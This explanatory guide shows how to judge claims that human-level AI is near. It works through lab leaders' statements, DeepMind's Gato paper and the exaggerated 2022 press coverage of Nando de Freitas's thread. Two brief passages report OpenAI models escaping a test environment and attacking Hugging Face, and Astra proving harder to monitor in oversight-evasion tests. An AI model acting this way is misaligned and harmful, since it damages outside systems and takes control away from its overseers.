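# Claims that human-level AI is close, and how to assess them

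## What it means to say that human-level AI is close, and who says it

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all mental tasks. The term AGI dates to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a discussion of automated military production, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it around 2002. Few of their colleagues took the goal seriously then. Building AGI is now the stated aim of several large companies, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Since 2022, leaders of such companies have repeatedly said that AGI is near, that they know how to build it, or that it is already here.

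There is no agreed test for human-level AI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Franzen (2026) recalled this definition in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* when the company launched its latest model. It is based on paid work done without much supervision. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed comparing a system with skilled adults instead. In their scheme, a "competent" AGI outperforms half of them at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a "superhuman" one outperforms them all.

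Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that definitions of AGI differ partly because breadth of ability is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models could attempt almost anything but were barely articulate. Two careful people can therefore look at the same machine and disagree, one holding that AGI arrived years ago and the other that the machine still lacks something essential. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would recognise, but its president, Greg Brockman, concedes in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026) that it has not happened that way.

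### A few working terms

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training is the process of adjusting those numbers. Most claims about AGI concern large language models, which start by learning to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*) that this first stage produces a base model with broad knowledge. He said the model then practises using that knowledge to solve problems, and a last stage works on its behaviour and usability.

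Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Companies often convey it by counting GPUs, the specialised chips that do the calculation. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. Scaling means improving models by increasing their size, training data and compute. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

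An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions such as opening programs, running code or filling in web forms. It can work through many steps without a person prompting each one.

Superintelligence and the singularity can both be confused with AGI. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability, which is a higher bar than AGI. The singularity is even less precisely defined. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the word, used it to mean an acceleration that begins with human-level AI around 2029 and ends with people and computers merging around 2045.

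### Three kinds of claim

"Human-level AI is close" can mean that AGI already exists (an arrival claim), that it will exist by a given year (a date claim), or that we know how to build it and only have to carry out the work (a method claim). Each claim requires different evidence.

An arrival claim is about systems that people can already examine. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made one in a September 2026 post on X, and Duprey (2026) quoted it in the headline *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*. Supporting such a claim requires a definition and measurements across the whole range of tasks that the definition covers. On OpenAI's wording, that would mean something like taking a broad sample of paid work and measuring what share of it, by value, the system does on its own better than people do. Demonstrations cannot establish that share, because the company chooses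 which feats to show. Twenty impressive feats are compatible with a share of 10% or of 80%. Whether the definition uses "most" or "all" also matters a great deal, since a single persistent weakness disproves an "all" claim but barely affects a "most" claim.

Claims about when human-level AI will arrive concern systems that nobody can test yet, so the evidence is indirect: measured trends, reasons to expect them to continue, and the forecaster's past record. These claims should also come with a probability. In October 2023, Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. If 2028 ends without AGI, that alone will not show that Legg was foolish, since he gave it even odds. The same miss would count heavily against someone who had said 95%.

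A method claim is a claim about how human-level AI will be reached. Nando de Freitas, then a research director at DeepMind, made a famous one on Twitter in May 2022, when he wrote "The Game is Over!" and argued that only scaling problems remained. The relevant evidence is whether models keep improving at the things they do badly as the same method is scaled up, or whether some gap remains however much compute is used. Method claims are the hardest of the three to refute, because a defender can always blame a failure on too little scale. They are more useful when the speaker names a present weakness and predicts that scaling will remove it. They also don't imply a date, because a company may know how to build something and still lack the chips, power or money.

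If human-level AI arrives as soon as someone claims it will, somebody evidently had a method for building it. But having a method doesn't mean that human-level AI is close, and much confusion comes from hearing "we know how to build it" as "we have nearly built it".

### Who has said what

Several speakers, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have moved between these kinds of claim. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI", adding "as we have traditionally understood it", a qualifier that Futurism noted leaves much open. Fortune (2025) reported that the same post suggested the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. By September 2025 he was giving a date, telling the newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if 2030 came without models that do things people cannot. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass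 human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026; first published in 2025) quotes the remark. That bar is higher than AGI in one respect and lower in another, since a model might do some superhuman things and still fail at ordinary ones.

In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that we are now in the singularity, and Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a rival, wrote much the same on X. Musk was replying to a post about recent advances, including an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put the idea to the analyst Brian Jackson, who disagreed because the models were pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. Before Astra's release, Altman was more guarded when he used the term AGI. He told customers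 at a preview that he expected the model to invent things that matter, and called this "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, 2026).

In April 2026 Brockman made a claim about the method for reaching AGI, and in September he claimed that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that Huang announced AGI in March, then told investors on 26 August that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had arrived for certain tasks. Eleven days later he announced AGI again.

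The dissenters dispute different parts of the claim. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on Kantrowitz's podcast in March 2025 that scaling up language models would not reach human level, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar argument against the method in *The New York Times* that September. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, accepted in his 2018 book *2062* that machines would match people but put the date decades away. Goertzel and Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, dispute that human-level AI has arrived. Bach argues that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and run on far less compute, though OpenAI's definition does not require such efficiency. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Doing what a person can do, but faster, sounds more like a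 description of human-level AI than an argument against it, so his case rests on the lack of creativity.

| Date | Speaker and role at the time | Statement | Kind of claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Toby Walsh, AI professor | Machines match people around 2062 | Date, far off | His book |
| May 2022 | Nando de Freitas, DeepMind research director | "The Game is Over!"; scaling remains | Method | His Twitter post |
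| 2023 | Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google, and Peter Norvig, Stanford | Language models are already general | Arrival | Musser |
| October 2023 | Shane Legg, DeepMind co-founder | 50% chance by 2028 | Date | Interview with Patel |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI chief executive | "confident we know how to build AGI" | Method | His blog, in Futurism |
| March 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind chief executive | Roughly five to ten years away | Date | Remarks to reporters |
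| March 2025 | Yann LeCun, Meta chief AI scientist | Scaling language models will not suffice | Denies method | Kantrowitz's podcast |
| September 2025 | Sam Altman | Would be surprised by no superhuman abilities by 2030 | Date | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| September 2025 (as reported) | Dario Amodei, Anthropic chief executive | AI better than people "in almost everything" by 2027 | Date | Quiroz-Gutierrez, second-hand |
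| September 2025 | Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Scaling alone will not produce AGI | Denies method | His newspaper essay |
| April 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI president | Text models are "going to go to AGI" | Method | Kantrowitz |
| July 2026 | Sam Altman; Elon Musk | We are in the singularity | Arrival, of a vaguer threshold | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| By 3 September 2026 | Sam Altman | Astra's expected inventions are "very AGI-like" | Arrival, hedged | Axios |
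| 3 September 2026 | Greg Brockman | "Welcome to the AGI era" | Arrival | Fried |
| 6 September 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia chief executive | AGI has arrived | Arrival | TechSpot |
| September 2026 | Ben Goertzel; Joscha Bach, AGI researchers | Today's systems do not qualify | Denies arrival | Musser |

Legg, Hassabis, LeCun, Marcus and Walsh all made these statements before Astra existed, and any of them may have moved since.

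### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems can now do much more than the chatbots of 2022. Astra works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, and OpenAI has shown it laying out a circuit board, building a 3D game and drafting a tax return from a wage form. The change is larger still in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Altman discussed that work in October with Cheeky Pint, in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), along with the critical security flaws that models had found in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has placed in its "critical"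 category for cyberattack ability, meaning that it may find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. But Astra's abilities are uneven. It scores almost perfectly on some tests and trails Anthropic's Claude on others. Agents also still rely heavily on notes they write to themselves for memory. Brockman finds it remarkable how much they can do with these notes, but whether this amounts to learning on the job is open to question.

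### Why it matters, and how to check

Musser writes that the idea of AGI has steered trillions of dollars of investment. For some years the term also had contractual force between OpenAI and Microsoft, though Brockman says that link has ended (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). An investor who mistakes a method claim for an arrival claim may pay for revenue that is years off.

The American review of new models before release is voluntary, and Europe has no pre-release check (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). If AGI has arrived, as some claim, governments are already late, but a government that acts on badly wrong claims could write hasty law for machines that do not exist.

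Claims that human-level AI is close affect workers' choices about training and careers. Altman has said he can easily imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in today's economy "in the not very distant future", and a 25-year-old would plan differently if that were five years away rather than thirty. People who plan for safety need lead time most. Altman told Axios that progress on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and safety will probably set the pace from here on, and OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. If these planners dismiss a claim that turns out to be true, they lose preparation time they cannot get back. They may also waste effort and lose credibility by working on the wrong problem if they believe a false claim.

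Checking a claim of this sort goes roughly as follows.

1. Find the speaker's original words, with the date and whatever the speaker was replying to.
2. Compare them with the headlines and note what reporters added or dropped.
3. Restate the claim with a definition, a deadline where it has one, and a result that would show it wrong.
4. Check the test scores behind it, including who ran the test and under what conditions.
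5. If the argument rests on a trend, ask what the trend measures and what could bend it.
6. Ask what the speaker gains if people believe the claim, and what the speaker can see that outsiders cannot.
7. Look at how similar predictions have fared since the 1950s.
8. Score recent predictions by lab leaders and by sceptics under the same rules.
9. Set the claim beside surveys of researchers and independent forecasts.
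10. Decide how far to change your mind, preferably as a number.

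## Find the original words: the DeepMind remark of May 2022

Nando de Freitas wrote "The Game is Over!" in a short Twitter thread on 14 May 2022. The full thread does not support the claim that DeepMind had built human-level AI or was about to, though the phrase could suggest either when quoted alone.

### The thread

De Freitas was answering an opinion piece by the columnist Tristan Greene, *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (The Next Web, 13 May 2022). DeepMind had just announced Gato, a single AI system that could do several hundred different tasks. Greene argued that neither Gato nor OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could learn new things without training, which he considered the first problem on the way to AGI. He did not rule AGI out, but he thought it unlikely in our lifetimes.

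De Freitas began his reply "Someone's opinion article. My opinion:" and went on "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The Next Web printed the full thread, and The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* quotes the opening post in the same words, so the wording is not in doubt. Given what he was replying to, "the Game" probably meant the argument about how to reach AGI, though he did not say so.

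The rest of the opening post lists things still to improve. De Freitas wanted models that were bigger, safer, more efficient with compute and faster at producing output. He also wanted smarter memory, more modalities (kinds of input and output, such as sound or video) and "INNOVATIVE DATA". The list ends with "on/offline", which probably means learning from acting in an environment as well as from stored records.

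"Solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI," he wrote next. He said this still required research, such as work on S4, a network design for handling long sequences, but not philosophy about symbols, because big networks had no trouble creating and using them. He was criticizing an old position in AI, long defended by Gary Marcus, that neural networks need some built-in machinery for manipulating symbols, as in logic or algebra.

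He closed by agreeing with other researchers. He wrote that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, "is right", next to an emoji of a cat. Al-Sibai, in *Google Says It's Closing in on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, took this as support for Sutskever's suggestion that some networks may be "slightly conscious". De Freitas may have meant that, but the post does not mention consciousness. He also sided with Rich Sutton, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods using more and more compute outperform hand-built knowledge. De Freitas called the lesson sweet and said he had learned it from Geoffrey Hinton a decade earlier.

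De Freitas gave no date, probability or definition of AGI in the thread. He came closest to a timeline in a later reply, when the machine learning researcher Alex Dimakis asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human. De Freitas answered "Far still". *'The Game is Over'* (Cuthbertson, 2022) reported this answer, although its headline put DeepMind on the verge of human-level AI. In other replies, de Freitas said safety was probably the biggest challenge. So he had made a claim about method and, when asked about Gato, said it was not close.

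### How Gato works

De Freitas oversaw the Gato project and is the last-named author of its paper, so the paper is the natural place to look for his evidence. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes a single neural network that plays Atari games, captions photographs, chats and stacks blocks with a robot arm, all using the same weights (the numbers adjusted during training).

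The trick is to make all of these look like text. A language model works on tokens, which are whole numbers standing for short pieces of writing, and the DeepMind team converted everything else into the same kind of sequence:

- Pieces of text receive numbers from 0 to 31,999.
- Button presses in a game are already whole numbers, all below 1,024.
- Joint angles and motor forces vary continuously. The team squeezed each one into the range from −1 to 1, cut that range into 1,024 equal bins, and numbered the bins from 32,000 to 33,023.
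- Images become squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in the order in which one reads a page. A small additional network turns each square into a list of numbers that the main network can use.

A stretch of play then becomes a line of tokens: what the agent observed, a separator, what it did, what it observed next, and so on. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The training procedure minimises this quantity:

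loss = −Σ m(l) × log p(token l | all earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The switch m(l) is 1 if the token is text or an action and 0 if it is an image or another observation, so Gato learns to predict what an expert would do at each moment but not how the world will respond.

The experts were mostly other programs. For the simulated tasks, DeepMind recorded specialist agents that had each learned by trial and error, and found it effective to keep only the episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's best sustained score. At test time, the researchers gave Gato a recording of a successful attempt at the task, up to 1,024 tokens long, and Gato continued from there. Only this demonstration indicated which task Gato was supposed to do.

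Gato has about 1.2 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. This was small even for 2022, when Google's language model PaLM had 540 billion. The team kept Gato small so that it could control a real robot without delay. Training took about four days.

### What Gato could do

Gato's 604 tasks are 596 control tasks, such as games and robot movements, and eight collections of text and images. The count somewhat overstates their variety, because 254 of the control tasks come from a single 3D environment called DM Lab. Gato scored above 50% of expert level on more than 450 tasks, or about three quarters. On this scale, 0% is the score of an agent acting at random and 100% is the score of the specialist for that task, so 50% can still be fairly poor play.

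The results varied a good deal from one environment to another:

| Environment | Tasks in training | Gato's results |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | Above 50% of expert level on 44, above 80% on 35, above 90% on 3 |
| DM Control Suite (simulated bodies and machines) | 30 | Above 50% on 21, above 80% on 18 |
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 46 | Above 80% on all but 3 |
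| Atari games | 51 | At or above the average human on 23, more than double on 11 |

Gato was weak at conversation. Reed and colleagues say that its replies were often superficial or factually wrong, and they hand-picked the sample dialogues they printed.

The key experiment for a claim about scale compared networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After the same amount of training data, the larger networks scored consistently higher on average across the control tasks, all of which the networks had trained on.

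The team also trained a second network of Gato's full size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human on 44 games, against Gato's 23. Reed and colleagues take this as a hint that a bigger Gato would do better. That is reasonable, because Gato had to fit hundreds of other tasks into a network of the same size, and only about a fifth of its training samples came from Atari. But the result also means that, at this size, training on many tasks together had not made Gato better at Atari than training on Atari alone.

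To test how the network handled new tasks, the researchers removed four tasks from the training data, then fine-tuned the network on each one, training it a little further on a limited number of demonstrations. They used the 364-million-parameter version to save compute. Earlier training on all the remaining data gave the best results for balancing a pole on a cart and for a simulated assembly task. In the DM Lab apple-collecting task, it gave no visible improvement over earlier training on other DM Lab tasks alone. For the Atari game of boxing, earlier training gave no benefit, and a network starting from scratch seemed to do better.

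The most impressive result came from the real robot arm. The only stacking in Gato's training data was of a red block on a blue one. The team collected 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated examples. Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on the blue-on-green demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. In simulated stacking, larger versions of Gato needed fewer demonstrations to adapt.

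Gato could not learn a new environment from its prompt. In early tests, including a demonstration in the prompt made no significant difference. The reason may be limited memory, because 1,024 tokens sometimes cover only a few moments of play when the sequence includes images.

### The steps between Gato and AGI

The paper showed that one network can do many tasks it has trained on, and that larger versions do them better. Reed and colleagues also predicted that performance on all tasks would rise with scale, and that more scale and more work on the same approach could produce "a useful general-purpose agent". De Freitas went further, writing that solving the scaling challenges would deliver AGI. All of these claims could be true, but the measurements support the paper's predictions less than its findings, and De Freitas's claim least.

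The largest gap is between trained and untrained tasks. An AGI must handle many tasks it wasn't trained on, but the comparison of three model sizes covers only trained ones. The stacking results are some evidence that scale also helps with new tasks. The boxing result suggests that earlier training may not help when a new task looks different.

Another problem is the distance between the last point on the curve and human level. The three networks span a factor of about 15 in size, and a score of 100% means matching a specialist program at playing Atari or moving a simulated arm. Even a score of 100% on every task would be little evidence that a network could run a business or do research.

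A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI* also pointed out that training a Gato first requires training all the specialist agents it copies. For most human work there are no such agents, and few complete records of what an expert saw and did at each moment. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a web-scale dataset for control tasks, though they suggest that online games, driving records and video could fill part of the gap.

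Much of de Freitas's list matches the known limits of Gato, which had a short memory, learned only from stored records, lacked data for control, and had to stay small to run quickly. By calling these "scaling challenges", he assumed that researchers would solve them and that nothing else was missing. He may have been right, but the Gato paper reports no experiment on either assumption. His claim is also hard to refute because the list is so broad that almost any later advance could count as better memory or innovative data.

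Whether AGI is close also depends on how hard it would be to scale up existing systems. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* points out that scaling may not be easy, even if it is the only problem left. Training GPT-3 had taken about 1.3 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and nobody knew how many tasks beyond Gato's 600 an AGI would have to perform.

### Greene's and Marcus's objections

Greene compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games, as opposed to one game that you can play in 600 ways. On this view, Gato was a bundle of narrow systems rather than a general one. The comparison only partly holds. Storing 600 games does not help a console run the next one, but Gato's earlier training raised its success rate at stacking blue on green from almost zero to 60%. Its results on boxing, though, fit Greene's comparison well.

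His stronger objection to Gato was that it couldn't learn new things without training. But Gato had a very short memory, so its failure is weak evidence about what larger successors could do. After reading the thread, Greene had written that AGI was decades away, "centuries, perhaps". He had also put GPT-3 in the same dead end as Gato, and later evidence counts against him on that point. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) cites a test called ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without written instructions. GPT-6 Astra, a descendant of GPT-3, scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. These scores don't make Astra an AGI, but it is far from a system that can only replay its stored games.

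Marcus attacked the method in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He named the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but conceded that the name was not entirely fair, since de Freitas knew that making models bigger would not be enough. His evidence was a pattern of odd errors. For instance, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could paint an astronaut on a horse but had trouble with "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Critics had described such failures in neural networks in 1988. Because the failures had persisted despite enormous growth in data and parameters, Marcus thought a fundamental rethink was needed, with ideas from the study of the human mind. He called it "inductive folly" to conclude from success on a few problems that the same strategy would solve them all. He also quoted Murray Shanahan, a DeepMind researcher, who saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to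 human-level generalisation.

The best-known reply is Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. It observes that each GPT model had been better than the one before, as Marcus admitted, and that for about ten years people had wrongly expected the gains from scale to stop. One model's errors were therefore poor evidence about what a much larger model would do.

I think both sides have a point here only if one keeps two questions apart.

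Marcus was right that nothing in Gato's results guaranteed that the same approach would lead to AGI. But he also extrapolated in his own forecast, from errors that had persisted so far, and parts of it now look wrong. He wrote in 2022 that no AI was remotely close to reading an arbitrary text well enough to understand what its writer meant, which is hard to reconcile with models that now carry out written requests across browsers and spreadsheets. Scale alone may not explain this progress, because the companies also changed their training methods.

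### What became of Gato, and of de Freitas's view

Researchers kept the goal of a single agent for many tasks but changed how they tried to build one. In October 2022, *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* described Gato as the first big attempt at a unified model for agents that act in a physical or simulated world, but judged that it did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still ranks Gato as the agent of its kind with the most diverse training. The same paper explains that training such an agent from scratch takes a great deal of compute, so researchers stopped copying the design and began to build on models that had already learned from text and images.

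One example is the Generalist Embodied Agent, from *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024). Its developers started with a multimodal LLM and taught it to handle robots, navigate, play video games and use software. They found that training by imitation alone provided too little varied data and left the agent bad at recovering from mistakes. According to *OmniActor* (2025), they added online reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises and learns from the results. It then succeeded in 83% of attempts at a simulated pick-up task in scenes it had never seen.

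*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that such agents may also benefit from learning to predict the effects of their actions, which Gato's training left out. De Freitas could reasonably reply that his list included online learning and new data, but a critic could also reasonably call these changes of method, and his thread contains no rule for settling the disagreement.

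De Freitas joined Microsoft AI as a vice president in September 2024. In an interview on 29 January 2025 (Microsoft AI, *Nando de Freitas*, 2025), he said that "Everything will change" and called AI the most transformative thing to happen to humanity since language. He again gave no date for AGI. Marcus has kept returning to the 2022 remark. In February 2025 he cited it as an example of certainty that more data and chips would be enough, but left out the allowance he had made for de Freitas in 2022 (Marcus, 2025). In a later essay, *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he declared the idea that scale is enough finished.

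### A checklist for recovering a statement

1. **Full text.** Find the whole post, speech or transcript, and read what follows the famous line. De Freitas's list of unfinished work comes straight after "The Game is Over!" If the original has gone, look for two separate copies that agree.
2. **Date.** Write down the day, and which systems existed then. In May 2022 ChatGPT was still six months away.
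3. **Audience.** Note whom the speaker was addressing and in what role. De Freitas was arguing with other people in the field on Twitter, and DeepMind had not announced that Gato was an AGI.
4. **What it answers.** Read the question, article or post that prompted the statement. Here it was a column arguing that AGI would probably not come in our lifetimes.
5. **Hedges.** Copy out words such as "my opinion", and record whether the speaker gave a date, a probability or a definition.
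6. **Follow-up answers.** Check the replies and later interviews for anything that narrows the claim, as "Far still" did.

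## See what the press added or left out

Within ten days of de Freitas's thread, several news outlets had reported that DeepMind said it was close to human-level AI, although DeepMind had not said this. The full thread is still available, so readers can compare the coverage with it and see where the story changed.

### The Independent's version

Cuthbertson's story in the *Independent* ran under the headline that DeepMind "says it is on verge of achieving human-level AI", but its first sentence attributes the claim to "a lead researcher". That is closer to the truth, though the researcher, de Freitas, had not written that AGI was close either. The phrase "on the verge" may come from Greene, whose follow-up column in The Next Web, *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, opens with the claim that, according to de Freitas, humanity was "apparently on the verge" of solving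 AGI within our lifetimes.

Cuthbertson then quoted the thread with changes. He joined the first two posts so that they look like one passage. "It's about making these models bigger" became "It's all about making these models bigger", and "Solving these scaling challenges" became "Solving these challenges". The quotation stops just before the sentence in which de Freitas said research was still necessary.

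The most damaging omission was the word "scaling". De Freitas's disputed claim was that the remaining problems were problems of scale. Without that word, he seems to say only that solving the remaining challenges will deliver AGI, which hardly anyone, including Marcus, would deny. The altered quotation is therefore milder than the original, while the headline above it is much stronger.

Cuthbertson also wrote that Greene's column had claimed "humans will never achieve AGI". Those words are in the column's headline, but they follow "makes me fear". In the text, published by The Next Web, Greene declined to say "never" and wrote that AGI seemed unlikely in our lifetimes. A few weeks later, in *The Long Uncertain Road to Artificial General Intelligence*, Greene (2022) guessed that humanity would get there around the early-to-mid 2100s. The *Independent* exaggerated both men's views, turning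 a disagreement about method and timing into one between "never" and "nearly there".

Cuthbertson did keep the answer "Far still" and de Freitas's remark that safety was probably the biggest challenge. Readers who reached the middle of the story could have noticed that neither fits the headline.

### How other outlets enlarged it

On 18 May Mail Online published its own version, *'The Game is Over!' Google's DeepMind says it is close to achieving*, in which Chadwick (2022) wrote that DeepMind "may be on the verge" of human-level AI. A summary line added that a DeepMind expert "suggests the hardest tasks to create a human-like AI are solved", though De Freitas had listed those tasks as still to do. Otherwise Chadwick was more careful than the *Independent*. He reported Greene's view fairly closely, paraphrased "Far still", and quoted a ZDNet columnist on how poor many of Gato's image captions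 were.

A day later, the Australian advertising trade magazine B&T ran the story as *The Robo-Pocalypse Is Upon Us! Google's DeepMind Says It's Close To Achieving* (2022). In this version, the company itself had "solved all the greatest problems", and Gato could do over 600 tasks as well as an ordinary person. Gato had actually scored below the average human on more than half of its Atari games. B&T does not credit the Mail, but the wording is close enough to suggest borrowing. A few lines below the claim that DeepMind had solved the problems, the article embedded de Freitas's first post, which listed work still to be done.

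Science Times (2022) credited the Mail but dropped the words "human-level", so it reported that DeepMind was on the verge of "attaining artificial intelligence". Roy (2022), in *Google's DeepMind says it is close to achieving 'human-level' artificial intelligence*, reused the Mail's headline and most of its opening sentence, changing "may be" to "seems to be".

A second line of copying began with TweakTown's *Google DeepMind claims they're close to achieving human-level AI*. Hometown Technology (2022), a blog, reworded that article phrase by phrase, apparently to avoid an exact match. It also changed de Freitas's words to "the game is finished" but still put them in quotation marks.

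| Outlet | Headline | Greene's view, as reported | "Far still" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Independent* (Cuthbertson) | DeepMind says it is on the verge | Never | Quoted |
| Mail Online (Chadwick) | DeepMind says it is close | Not for anyone alive today | Paraphrased |
| B&T | DeepMind says it is close | Never | Only that much work remains |
| TweakTown | DeepMind claims to be close | Perhaps never; not in our lifetimes | Missing |
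| Futurism (Al-Sibai) | Google says it is closing in | Not in our lifetimes | Missing |

### Why the changes happen

All five headlines present an employee's opinion as a company's statement, understandably, since far more readers have heard of Google than of de Freitas. The difference matters because a company has usually checked what it announces and will have to answer for it, while a researcher arguing on Twitter speaks for himself. Al-Sibai's last paragraph contradicts her own headline by noting that DeepMind had not called Gato capable of AGI.

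At many publications, an editor writes the headline separately from the reporter and considers how many people will click on it. The headline may be only loosely connected to the article. On 17 May, Slashdot reprinted much of the *Independent*'s text under a new headline, *DeepMind Unveils 'Gato' AI Capable of Completing a Wide Range of Complex Tasks*. The new headline was accurate, and the text did not have to change to fit it.

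When writers copy one another's reports, the qualifications get lost, because each writer works from the previous version and has little reason to look up the first. Copying also makes a claim look independently confirmed when it isn't. Someone who searched for the story in late May 2022 would have found half a dozen reports that agreed, nearly all based on one short thread.

Before a product launch, companies often brief reporters under embargo, which means the reporters agree to publish nothing before a set hour. This gives reporters time to prepare, but it also means that many stories appear at once with the same quotations, when few people outside the company have used the product and could contradict the company.

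These problems are avoidable, as MIT Technology Review's *The Hype Around DeepMind's New AI Model Misses What's Actually Cool About It* (23 May 2022) showed. Its reporter attributed the claim to de Freitas and then asked two of his co-authors about it. Jackie Kay compared such forecasts to predicting the stock market, and Scott Reed said most people in machine learning would avoid answering. The article also explained what was new about Gato. DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero had to forget Go before it could learn chess, while Gato learned many tasks together and could switch between them. MIT Technology Review called this a small but significant advance, and added that Gato did its tasks less well than specialist models. However, the article left out "Far still" and de Freitas's list, and most of the outsiders it quoted were critics.

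### What studies of AI coverage have found

It takes a sample of coverage, not anecdotes, to show how common bad headlines are. For the best-known early sample, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen in 2018 examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream UK outlets. According to the Reuters Institute press release *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives, 12% mentioned Elon Musk, and 33% relied on industry sources. The Institute's later article *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes the 33% as a share of individual sources rather than of articles. Either way, industry's share was almost twice that of universities.

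A more recent study happens to cover the month of the Gato stories. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, took 208 articles about AI from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, published between July 2021 and June 2022. Trained coders recorded whether each article stressed benefits or costs, and whom it cited. Overall, 46% stressed benefits and 37% costs. The split by source was much wider:

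| Who the article cited | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

A story's subject may explain both its sources and its tone, so the pattern doesn't show that company sources cause rosy stories. A reporter writing about a new product will naturally call its maker, and a reporter investigating a harmful one will call its critics. A story that stresses benefits also isn't necessarily exaggerated. Still, the pattern gives readers something easy to check: whether the story includes anyone who neither built nor sells the system.

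The study found surprisingly little hype. Most articles used neither grandiose language nor the language of disappointment, and the latter was more common. Hype was usually limited to a sentence or two linked to someone from industry, and the term AGI rarely appeared. But the study covered only three elite newspapers, which did not include any of the outlets that described DeepMind as close to human-level AI.

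Magalhães and Smit's *Less hype, more drama* (University of Manchester) reached a similar result for newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023. It found less hype than critics had thought, but a recurring assumption that AI's impact was unavoidable. The same assumption appears in the Gato coverage, where Cuthbertson wrote that de Freitas considered AGI "an inevitability", a word that appears nowhere in the thread.

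The tone of press coverage also varies by region. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to classify 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets, along with 4,000 articles on other subjects. It estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in China, India and the Middle East. But the chance was even higher for North American articles on other subjects, at 40.8%. A negative North American article about AI is therefore weak evidence of a problem with AI in particular.

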